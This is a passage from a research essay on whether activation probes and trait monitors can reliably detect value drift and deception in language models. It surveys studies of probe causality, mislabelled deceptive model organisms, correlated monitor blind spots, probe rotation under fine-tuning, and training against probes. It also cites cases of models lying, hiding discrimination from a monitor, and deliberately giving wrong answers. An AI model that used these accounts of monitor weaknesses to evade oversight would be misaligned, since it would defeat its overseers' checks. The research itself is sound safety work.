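All these tests measure a correlation between readings and drift. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes detect correlations and not necessarily causes, and they treat validation as a separate step after someone has proposed what a part of a network does. A monitor can be useful even if what it reads doesn't cause drift, but developers need some reason to expect the correlation to hold for a kind of drift they have never seen. A causal link would be a good reason.

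Steering provides half of the causal evidence. Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, describes a single difference-of-means direction that detects lies a model chose to tell. It scores a deceptive response above an honest response to the same scenario 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Adding the direction to the activations pushes the model towards the truth, even when it is prompted to keep lying, and this works better in larger models. Glover notes that other researchers have found deception directions that work for detection but not for steering.

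Successful steering shows that moving a model's activations along a direction is enough to change its behaviour. A low reading on the monitor is reassuring if the behaviour can't occur without that movement, which steering doesn't show. To test this, researchers have to remove the direction from a misbehaving model's activations and see whether the misbehaviour stops.

Ghosh (2026) ran a removal test in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings shifted too, so that the old falsehoods looked more like truths in the activations. Anyone who looked only at this agreement would probably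 have concluded that the probes were detecting the belief behind the answer.

When Ghosh removed the truth directions, however, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the position where the model produces its answer accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect, even though its readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers. Most of the persona's influence must reach the answer by another route. The results were similar for answers in full sentences and for models fine-tuned with LoRA. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

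In this experiment, the probe's reading and the model's answer changed together because the persona affected both. Some other influence might change only the answer, and the probe would then raise no alarm while the model affirmed falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues observed something like this when they fine-tuned a model to play historical figures. The model played them convincingly, but its truth readings hardly changed. The two studies reached different results on whether truth probes follow a persona, perhaps because they used different prompts and probes. In both, a model could change what it asserted without relying much on the truth direction.

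For a trait monitor, the corresponding test would be to remove all seven trait directions from a model organism that has drifted and count its misaligned answers again. If most of them disappeared, that kind of drift would probably be hard to produce without triggering the monitor. If most remained, the model could produce the behaviour without those directions, and a high detection rate would depend on training that happens to affect both the behaviour and the directions. The test should also be repeated with the model in several roles. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait, such as assertiveness, has a different direction under different personas, and its results imply that probes may work less well the further a model moves from its usual assistant role, which a drifted model may well have left.

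### Are the known positives really positive?

A measured miss rate is only as reliable as the labels on the test models, and labels for deception are very hard to get right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. Their concern is strategic deception, in which a model says something in order to create a false belief in someone else. To label an example, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

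Many deceptive acts don't require reasoning about what someone else will believe. An opossum that plays dead fools its predators by instinct, whereas a poker player who bluffs is thinking about what an opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which a model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have planned to conceal the discrimination, or merely picked up a habit of writing about some nationalities more harshly, and its summaries would look the same either way. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the situation, for example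 by changing what the model is told about its reader, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility may have been breached, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, and described itself snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze. The benchmark would count this reply as dishonest, though the model seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found them implausible. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.

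A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning and was very difficult to talk out of it. The effect was much weaker when the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. The simplest explanation is that the first prompt convinced Gemini. If so, its claim was a sincere mistake, and a lie detector should not have flagged it.

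One of Anthropic's five settings looks like a natural case of deliberate lying, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to questions when the user seems likely to misuse the right ones. But in a similar test, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model that wanted to deceive the user probably wouldn't have done. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying an instruction to reply with one letter. Other models may have had other reasons, so each test needs checking on each model.

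Wrong labels can make a monitor's measured miss rate too high or too low. Suppose a monitor catches every strategic lie and ignores all role-play, but 20% of the "lies" in the test are role-play. Its measured miss rate will be 20%, although its true miss rate is zero. The measured rate can also be too low, which is the error that makes silence look more reassuring than it is. For example, a monitor that responds mainly to theatrical language could do well on a test full of theatrical prompts and then miss every strategic lie.

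Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem, including taking labels from a model's chain of thought. A response would count as deceptive only if the chain of thought included an explicit intention to deceive. These labels are usually reliable for current models, but they can't show whether a monitor detects deception that is absent from the chain of thought. Activation monitoring is supposed to help when written reasoning is missing, so the test would leave out the most important cases.

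Detecting any statement that a model knows to be false is easier than detecting only strategic lies, because examples are more plentiful. It still requires knowing what the model believes. Researchers can try to train a known belief into a model, but they must then verify that the training worked. If the training also taught the model to hide the belief, there may be little behaviour to verify it with. Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents that act as well as talk, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. They accept that detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but object that nobody could currently demonstrate this, as a safety case requires.

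Cooney and colleagues tested this by surveying seven families of openly available model organisms, and they found limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. One model had been trained to treat the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. On new tasks, such as translating a sentence into a language with gendered grammar, it still assumed that the user was a man 23% of the time. The team's own versions did better, but they acted on the trained belief in only 60% and 78% of such tasks, depending on the base model. The team verified the beliefs by reading the models' chains of thought. They acknowledge that this is circular, because a red team can only include lies that it has some way of detecting. The test is therefore likely to be easier than the cases a developer fears most.

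They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They are more hopeful about using a detector as one of several tools for finding bad behaviour, where it doesn't matter whether the detector responds to lying or to something that usually accompanies lying.

The drift studies avoid much of this difficulty because they label a model by what it does rather than what it believes. Nghiem and colleagues compared their monitor with a separate safety test of 140 prompts, and the two agreed on whether a model was dangerous in 96.4% of cases. The difficulty returns for a model that has drifted but behaves well whenever people can judge it. A behavioural label would count that model as undrifted, so if the monitor flagged it, the test would record a false alarm. A developer who tuned the monitor to reduce false alarms would then be training it to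 ignore such models.

### Why quiet readings don't multiply

It is tempting to make up for a weak monitor by taking many readings. In the example with 30% invisible drift, one quiet reading multiplies the odds of drift by about 0.31. If ten readings were independent, they would multiply the odds by 0.31 ten times over and leave a probability of about one in a million. In fact the probability would never fall below 3.2%. The later readings can catch visible drift that the first one missed by chance, but they are all equally blind to the invisible kind. If u is the invisible share and r is the factor for visible drift, the odds after n quiet readings are

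odds before × (u + (1 − u) × rⁿ)

and only the second term gets smaller as n grows.

Using several monitors helps to the extent that they fail on different models. Two monitors that each miss 30% of drift would together miss 9% if their failures were independent, and the probability of drift when neither detects any could fall to about 1%. If both missed the same drift, the second monitor would add almost nothing. Monitors that developers calibrate on the same model organisms, or build from the same list of traits, are likely to be closer to this second case.

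*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured this effect in an ordinary classification task, where two AI agents triaged 82,332 cases. The first agent was wrong in 19.3% of cases and the second in 19.7%. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. The second agent was therefore wrong in about 69% of the cases the first got wrong. Disagreement between the agents was meant to reveal doubtful cases, but the agents agreed in 90.6% of the cases where the system still dangerously underestimated the risk after a cautious override.

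Repeated checking during training has a similar limit. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) considers a small model, the student, trained on those of its own outputs that a verifier accepts. The paper conjectures that the student's error rate eventually settles at about the rate of errors that the verifier couldn't detect at the start. If the student initially got 20% of tasks wrong and the verifier missed 30% of those errors, the error rate would settle at about 6%, however many rounds of training followed. Training can even reinforce the missed errors, because the student learns from the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The conjecture implies that the error rate will settle at a higher level when the student and the verifier come from the same family, since the verifier is then more likely to accept the student's errors. It also implies that the verifier's blind spot will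 grow as the student becomes more capable.

It therefore makes sense to combine monitors that depend on different things. McKenzie and colleagues found that activation probes and language models that read the text make different kinds of errors, and that a combination could outperform either for the same amount of compute. Adding even a weaker language model improved the results. A developer can check whether two monitors make different errors by counting how many of the model organisms missed by one are caught by the other. This count can't be calculated from each monitor's miss rate alone.

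### The value of an alarm

An alarm can be much stronger evidence than silence. It multiplies the odds of drift by

(1 − m) / f

If a monitor has a miss rate of 1.8% and a false-alarm rate of 2.0%, an alarm multiplies the odds of drift by about 49, raising its probability from 10% to about 85%. If the monitor cannot detect 30% of drift, an alarm still multiplies the odds by about 35 and raises the probability to about 79%. But drift after a quiet reading is then about 16 times as likely as it would be without this blind spot. An alarm can therefore be informative even when the monitor misses some kinds of drift, while silence is informative only if the monitor would have detected nearly every kind.

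An alarm also gives investigators a particular checkpoint to examine, and what they find may confirm or dispel the suspicion. When the monitor raises no alarm, they have no specific lead to follow and can learn more only by running a different test.

The false-alarm rate greatly affects how strong an alarm is as evidence of drift, but it hardly affects how strong silence is as evidence against it. If an unfamiliar kind of harmless training raised that rate to 20%, and the monitor still missed 30% of drift, an alarm would raise the probability of drift to only about 29%. Long harmless training runs raised the false-alarm rate to about 69% in one version of Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, and at that rate an alarm is nearly worthless as evidence. A developer therefore needs the null test mainly to interpret alarms, and the known positives and held-out kinds of drift mainly to interpret silence.

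## Does a trait direction keep its meaning while the model is trained?

A monitor's error rates apply to a later checkpoint only if its directions still represent the same traits there. Nghiem and colleagues find their seven directions in the starting model and reuse them at every checkpoint. If training changes how the model encodes honesty, the old honesty direction still produces a number that looks valid.

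### Shift and rotation

A fixed direction can fail if training shifts all the activations together. Suppose a probe for deception gives honest text an average score of 0 and deceptive text an average of 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and raises an alarm above 2. It catches about 98% of the deceptive text. If further training lowers every score by 3, the deceptive text averages 1 and the probe catches only 16% of it. The two averages are still 4 apart, so lowering the threshold to −1 would restore the probe's original accuracy.

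A shift in the activations is more likely to mislead a trait monitor than this probe, because the monitor measures how far a single average moves. It would show the fall of 3 as a change in the trait even if training had moved all the activations for an unrelated reason.

The other way to fail is for the concept's direction to rotate. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, works out the cost for a simple case, in which each class of text forms a round cloud of activations with the same spread σ. Let the averages of the two clouds be a distance D apart along the concept's new direction, and let the old direction be at an angle θ to it. Projecting the clouds onto the old direction shortens the gap to D cos θ but leaves the spread at σ, so

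share of separation kept = (D cos θ / σ) ÷ (D / σ) = cos θ

The table shows the effect on a probe whose classes start 2.5 standard deviations apart. The last column is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 at chance.

| Rotation | Separation kept | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.96 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.94 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.81 |
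| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

If a trait direction rotates during training and the monitor still uses the original direction, the change it shows is the real change multiplied by the cosine of the rotation angle. For example, if honesty falls by 0.6 along a direction that has rotated by 60°, the monitor shows a fall of 0.3. At 90° it shows no change, and beyond 90° it shows a rise.

Most studies of whether probes still work after further training report the AUC, which compares scores within one model and so doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) instead measures how many false alarms a frozen probe raises at the same threshold before and after an update. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests ranked prompts about as well in reasoning models as in the models those were built from, but at the original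 threshold, their false alarm rate on harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous rose from 29–42% to 38–68%.

### Why the studies disagree

The worst result for fixed directions comes from very small models. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used eight-layer models trained from scratch on short synthetic stories, with probes for details such as where a story takes place. Within 1,500 further training steps, the probes were close to chance in all three runs.

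*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports the largest rotation. Its researchers fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to lower their scores on a harmfulness probe, and kept refitting the probe as each model changed. The refitted probes rotated by up to about 90° from the original.

Tsatsos found much less damage in four families of open models. Tsatsos took probes from base models, which have learned only to predict text, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model. One was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model "distilled" from a stronger model, meaning that it learned from the stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts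 not used to train the probes. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted by the cosine formula, probably because part of the rotation was into directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found both results in the same models. The study used probes to detect whether a human or an AI had written a German text, in six base models and their post-trained versions (post-training turns a base model into an assistant). Moving a probe between the two versions reduced the separation between human and AI texts by at most 0.15 standard deviations on average when the probe used the tokens of the text itself. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss was 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations in the upper third of the layers. Laubrock rescaled each version's activations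 separately, which removes any overall shift, so these losses come from changes in direction. Many probes on the text tokens were too close to perfect for a small loss to show, but the short chat messages were harder to classify, and the largest loss on those was still only 0.16.

The token position therefore explains part of the disagreement. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of a prompt with no question or chat formatting after it, which is closer to reading the text than to reading the answer. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* supports this with a small check, in which fine-tuning lowered the AUC by 0.08 for probes applied to the model's response and by 0.03 for probes applied to the prompt. Nghiem and colleagues take their readings at the last input token, where Laubrock's probes performed worst.

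Reading the text tokens instead would make a trait monitor more stable, but possibly only because the drift occurs at other tokens. Post-training made Laubrock's models worse, on average, at saying who had written a text. To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations from one version of a model into the other. At the middle layer of two models, copying the activations at the text tokens barely affected the answers, while copying those at the tokens after the text reproduced the whole change. A monitor on the text tokens would have kept its meaning but not detected the change in behaviour.

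The kind of training matters too. The study with the 90° rotation used the probe's score as the training target, so a large change in the probe's readings is unsurprising. The angle may also overstate the change somewhat, because two probes can have different weights even when the concept has not moved. Tsatsos found a rotation of 37° to 44° under distillation when comparing probe weights, but 30° to 34° when comparing class averages. Dingeto's models were tiny, and their concepts may still have been forming.

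Among ordinary updates, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, seems to harm probes the most. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites a study of two models across three stages of post-training, in which most of the gap between frozen and freshly fitted probes appeared after the supervised stage. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, storing the weights at lower precision reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, but fine-tuning with small added weights did so in 43% to 54%. About one in seven fine-tuned cases ended with an AUC below 0.70, which the benchmark counts as unusable.

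In a preliminary test by Tsatsos, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, barely changed the model's activations. The average cosine similarity between activations before and after training was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for distillation. Tsatsos warns that the results from these few checkpoints can't be generalized to all reinforcement learning, and developers of the most capable models use far more of it.

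For trait monitoring, the most important factor may be which property the probe reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, probes for personal data in a text had a large drop in 57% of cases, while probes that separate dangerous requests from safe ones that resemble them had one in only 8%. Narrow details, like the places and objects in Dingeto's stories, seem to be more fragile than broad properties. But a probe for a broad property can also keep working because it responds to alarming words, which are the same whichever model processes them. This probably explains part of the performance of Tsatsos's probes, which reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on one set of prompts and 0.67 to 0.84 on the other. A classifier that saw only the characters of the prompts, and no activations, reached 0.73 and 0.64.

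These studies label harmfulness and authorship as properties of a text, whereas honesty and power-seeking are properties of the model, which training can change even when the prompts stay the same. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) has the closest test of a model property, using probes to predict whether a model will answer a task correctly. A probe from step 200,000 of one model's training still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, while the AUC of another probe design fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The first probe's stability is encouraging, but correctness is a skill rather than a trait like honesty, and an AUC of 0.75 is too low for a safety case to rely on.

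So a trait monitor works under different conditions from those in which probes last longest. It reads a disposition of the model at the token where the answer forms, often after supervised fine-tuning. A developer should expect a frozen trait direction to lose some of its meaning and should measure how much. The angle between the old and new directions is a poor measure on its own, because directions unrelated to safety can rotate just as much. Tsatsos built 38 of them from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and they rotated about as far under distillation as the safety direction did.

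### Freeze or refit?

Finding the direction again in each new checkpoint, the obvious remedy, can hide the drift. Suppose that in the reference checkpoint, the average projection on the honesty direction is 10 for prompts that tell the model to be honest, 0 for prompts that tell it to be dishonest, and 8 for neutral prompts. After training, all three averages are 3 lower, at 7, −3 and 5.

A frozen monitor shows a fall of 3 in honesty. A refitted monitor that takes its scale from the new averages shows no change, because the neutral prompts are still four-fifths of the way from dishonest to honest. The frozen monitor is right if training has made the model less honest under every instruction, and the refitted one is right if training has moved all the activations for some other reason. The readings are the same in both cases, so they can't show which monitor is right.

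Refitting a supervised probe also requires labelled activations from the new checkpoint. If the labels describe the text, such as whether an answer is harmful, they stay correct when the model changes, so developers can run the old examples through the new checkpoint and refit the probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, retraining probes on the updated model's activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. But a label such as "the model knows this is false" describes the model, and further training can make the label wrong. People may be unable to supply new labels for the advanced work that makes a model hard to evaluate.

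Sometimes the information fades from the activations, and refitting the probe can't recover it. Dingeto trained a 160-million-parameter model to keep certain words readable from its activations, then continued ordinary training without that requirement. At first, a newly fitted probe identified which of 64 words had appeared eight tokens earlier with 99% accuracy. After 250 steps, the accuracy of a newly fitted probe fell to 32%. Developers who saw only a frozen probe fail could not tell whether the information had faded or its direction had rotated.

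### Maps between checkpoints

An alignment map is an attempt to keep the old direction usable without new labels. Developers run both checkpoints on the same texts and find a matrix A and an offset b for which

A h′(x) + b ≈ h(x)

where h′(x) is the new checkpoint's activation on text x and h(x) is the old one's. The frozen probe then reads the translated activation, A h′(x) + b. Nobody has to label the texts, because each one serves only to pair two activations.

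Such maps work well on properties of text. Dingeto fitted them on about 7,000 pairs and fully restored the failed probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half the loss, and the rest required stretching or skewing the activations in 16 to 64 dimensions. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, maps repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70, but the probes for personal data returned almost exactly to their original level. Maps fitted on wrongly paired activations failed, as they should. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites a study of post-training stages in which maps closed much of the gap, but some gave worse results than a fresh probe and some gave worse results than the frozen one.

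For drift in values, a map has the same weakness as refitting. It makes the new activations look like the old ones, whether they differ because of a harmless change in encoding or a change in the model's dispositions. In the honesty example, a map that added 3 to every projection would fit perfectly and erase the fall. Even a map fitted on texts that have nothing to do with values could still remove the signal used by Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, which works because misalignment shows up on neutral prompts.

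A restricted map would have less room to absorb drift than a full map, which has almost 17 million entries in A for activations of 4,096 numbers. But even 16 dimensions, the low end of Dingeto's range, are more than enough to cancel seven trait readings, and a pure rotation repairs too little. Both studies tested their maps on properties of text, which training can't alter, so neither measured how much real drift a map would erase. Developers could measure this by fitting a map to a model organism with known drift and checking whether the monitor still raises an alarm.

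### Reference prompts

A better option is to test the monitor on prompts that people can label however advanced the model's work becomes, such as statements about which country a city is in. If a truth probe still separates the true statements from the false ones at the new checkpoint, its direction has probably not rotated far, and a change in its readings on other prompts is more likely to reflect a change in the model.

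Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used reference prompts in this way. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that describe an AI with some unusual habit, such as promoting animal welfare, and that mention invented companies and products. They then used a truth probe from the original model to score statements about whether various people, companies and things exist. In Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUC for telling real ones from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. Its AUC on plain true and false statements about translations, numbers and cities fell only from 1.00 to between 0.97 and 0.99, which suggests that the probe still detected truth after fine-tuning. In a version of DeepSeek with 284 billion parameters, the AUC on these plain statements stayed at 1.00.

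The frozen probe had detected a real change in the model's beliefs. When the researchers measured whether the model preferred the answer "real" or "fictional", the probability it gave to the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, being real had risen from 3% to 53%. The reference statements gave a reason to trust the probe, but they have to appear in the same format as the readings they support. When Nutter and colleagues put the plain statements into a chat, the probe's average AUC fell from about 0.97 to between 0.87 and 0.90.

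Reference prompts can also help identify what went wrong. If the average scores of true and false statements move together, the activations have shifted. If the gap between them narrows, the direction may have rotated or the information may have faded. To tell which, developers can fit a new probe on the same statements, which recovers the gap after a rotation but not after fading. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* found that measurements on the old model partly predict which monitors will fail, so developers can check those monitors first.

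A direction that works on reference prompts may not mean the same thing on other text. Laubrock trained a probe to recognise AI-written newspaper articles, but in the same models it rated short chat messages written by humans as more AI-like than those written by AI. A truth probe could likewise work on simple statements about cities and fail on claims about an operating system that no person has fully read.

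Traits are also harder to test than truth. People can label a story in which somebody seizes power, and running it through the old and new checkpoints would test whether the model still represents power-seeking in the same way. This can't show whether the model itself seeks power. To test that, developers need model organisms built from the new checkpoint, with dispositions they have verified on work that people can judge. Rebuilding them after each long stretch of training would be expensive, but it is the most direct check that a trait direction still corresponds to the trait it was labeled with.

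### Monitors used in training

Grosse's sketch of a safety case keeps the monitored features out of training, because training a model against a fixed monitor can make the monitor stop flagging it without improving its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* argues that this rule can have exceptions. In its experiments, models trained against probes that were updated after every training step gave less harmful help and became more honest. On the honesty benchmark MASK, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss of general ability.

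The researchers then fitted new linear probes to see whether the properties were still readable. The new harmfulness probes had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before the training. The new honesty probes had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. On the MASK questions, probes fitted before the training were much weaker, with an AUC of 0.73, and those fitted afterwards were slightly weaker still, at 0.69 to 0.72.

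This is good evidence that using probes in training doesn't have to destroy the information they read. But it comes from short runs of 30 to 50 steps on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do. Harmlessness also improved in an odd way, because the models almost never refused harmful requests and often produced broken text or changed the subject. For example, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas when asked for bomb-making instructions.

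A safety case about drift has to show how far the model has moved since the reference checkpoint. A fresh probe on the final model can show that harmfulness still has a direction there, but not how far the model has moved. If that direction is at nearly 90° to the old one, readings of the final model along the old direction are almost worthless, and readings along the new direction have no earlier value to compare with. A developer who trains with probes would therefore have to set aside other monitors, built from different examples and never used in training, and check them on reference prompts at both checkpoints. Even these monitors might not be fully independent, since training against one honesty probe could change what all the others measure.

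## What if a more capable model's concepts do not match the labelled directions?

People choose the traits and write the prompts that define them, so a trait monitor covers only concepts that people already have. A more capable model may use different concepts, so a direction can keep its meaning through training and still be the wrong one to watch.

A more capable model may have a concept that matters for safety but that people have no word for. For example, thousands of copies of a model working together might develop a way of favouring one another that is not quite what people mean by loyalty or collusion. Nobody would write prompts for this concept, so no labelled direction would track it.

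A labelled direction may also match the human concept in every case people can check but differ from it in cases they can't. For example, an honesty direction might track whether a statement would seem honest to a person rather than whether it is honest.

Finally, the model may drift along directions that nobody monitors, even if all its concepts are familiar. This concern is the easiest to quantify.

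### How much of a change can seven directions catch?

An activation in LLaMA or Mistral has 4,096 numbers, and Nghiem and colleagues monitor seven directions. Suppose that training moves the average activation by a distance of 1 in a random direction. The squares of the 4,096 entries of this change add up to 1, and since no entry is special, each square is 1/4,096 on average. The axes can be rotated so that the first seven cover the same space as the seven trait directions. The average share of the squared length that falls in that space is then

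7 / 4,096 ≈ 0.0017, or 0.17%

Overlap between the trait directions does not affect how much of a random change they capture, as long as none of them is a linear combination of the others. Only about one random change in a million would have as much as 1% of its squared length in the space these directions span. Capturing half of the squared length would take 2,048 directions.

The drift that researchers have measured is much easier to catch than random drift. In the main test, the trait directions missed far fewer dangerous checkpoints than seven random directions did. If each harmful training run had moved the activations in a new random direction, the trait directions would have done no better than the random ones. Harmful runs evidently push the activations in similar directions, and the trait directions point partly the same way. If a change is at 60° to the monitored space, the monitor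 captures cos² 60°, or 25%, of its squared length, which is nearly 150 times the share for a random change.

Even the random directions caught more than half of the dangerous checkpoints. A monitor can work with a small share of the change if that share is consistent. Both checkpoints process the same fixed prompts, so even a small movement is measurable. If harmful runs resemble one another, the same movement recurs and the monitor can be calibrated to detect it.

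It is less clear how concentrated drift is in the full space. Most of the variation in the seven readings lay along one axis, but the trait directions overlap, so their readings tend to move together anyway. The main experiments also used LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few dimensions. Training that changes all the weights may spread the drift more widely.

The monitor can also miss a concentrated change. A random change nearly always has a small component along the seven monitored directions, but a change along a direction at right angles to all seven has none. A reading that shows little movement therefore gives only limited assurance. A developer could measure how much of the change lies outside the space spanned by the seven directions, and investigate if the amount is unusually large. But harmless training also produces changes outside that space, so their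 size alone is weak evidence of harm.

### A reader that learns what people would believe

The worry about directions that fail on hard cases is older than trait monitoring. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some actions look good only because they tamper with the cameras. The prediction model has information about the tampering, but the predicted images don't show it. The problem is how to train the model to report such information.

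ARC's *ELK prize results* uses the example of a diamond that may have been stolen while a hacked camera still shows it in place. The obvious approach is to train a "reporter", a second model that reads the activations of the original model (the predictor) and answers questions such as whether the diamond is there. People supply the training answers for cases they can judge. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond, while a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the camera would conclude. The two agree unless the camera is inaccurate.

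The training may even favour the human simulator. Suppose that people label 1,000 cases and that hacked cameras fool them in ten. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990. If people threw out every doubtful case, the two reporters would match the remaining labels equally well, so the labels could not be used to pick the right one.

One strategy that received an honourable mention from ARC was to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. If two worlds produce the same camera picture, a human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so a reporter that gives different answers must be using something other than the picture. But a reporter could earn this reward by reacting to any difference between the worlds, such as the temperature of the vault.

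ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If the predictor represented the vault only as a mass of particles, its model might contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "the diamond".

The prompts that define an honesty direction use a human word, which the model learned from human writing. The resulting direction could follow what the model treats as true or what people would accept as true. These differ only where people can be fooled, and people can often be fooled about work that is hard to evaluate. A trait direction is a very simple reporter, far too simple to simulate a person by itself. This is only partly reassuring, because a large language model already represents a great deal about what people believe, and a probe would only have to find that information.

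### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers can imitate this situation by taking questions whose answers they know and training a probe only on the easy ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each one answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes systematic mistakes when it contains the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

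The team trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves:

(AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the average AUC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, 0.53, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's contexts, 0.87. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap, for an AUC of about 0.79. With no increase in difficulty, it recovered 89%. A plain difference of means, the method behind trait directions, recovered 69% on the hard questions overall but only 39% on one set of science questions.

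This is good evidence that a probe can read what a model has learned even when the model's output is wrong, and that much of this ability remains when the difficulty increases. But the conditions were favourable. The easy labels were all correct, and the researchers had trained each model on the right answers under Alice's name, so the model had already learned what the probe was meant to find. The probes' training also never rewarded agreeing with a mistaken person, which is the danger in the diamond example.

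Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained one probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder tasks alongside several methods that use no labels. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The team added a distraction to one of the two solutions at random. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with that solution, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. For most methods, it fell by less than 5 points when the distraction was extra punctuation, and by less than 2 when it was a change of tense.

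The methods did worse on a set of political statements. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except one group of combined probes produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. The methods tended to find whatever feature stood out most in the model's activations. In safety-relevant work, that feature could be whether people believe a statement, rather than whether it is true.

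The size of the model also mattered. When the task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUC of 0.87 in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 0.67 in one with 8 billion. The larger model's result is surprisingly good given how little the two tasks have in common. If larger models represent truth more clearly, probes trained on easy labels may work better on other tasks in those models. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and a larger model may also have clearer representations of other concepts that a probe could learn instead of truth.

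Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong, because nobody has the right answers for the real task. A developer could get some warning by testing the monitor on progressively harder work, for instance by calibrating it on the easiest quarter of the work that people can judge and testing it on each harder quarter. If accuracy falls steadily, the developer should not expect it to recover on work that people can't label. If accuracy stays level, the monitor may well work on slightly harder tasks, but the test can't rule out a sudden drop in accuracy where people start to be fooled.

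### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

A capable system can have useful concepts that the best human experts lack, and people can learn at least some of them. The main evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its activations for such concepts.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The team looked for a sparse vector onto which the model's activations projected more strongly at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the alternatives. Nobody had to label the positions, because the search had already separated the preferred line from the others.

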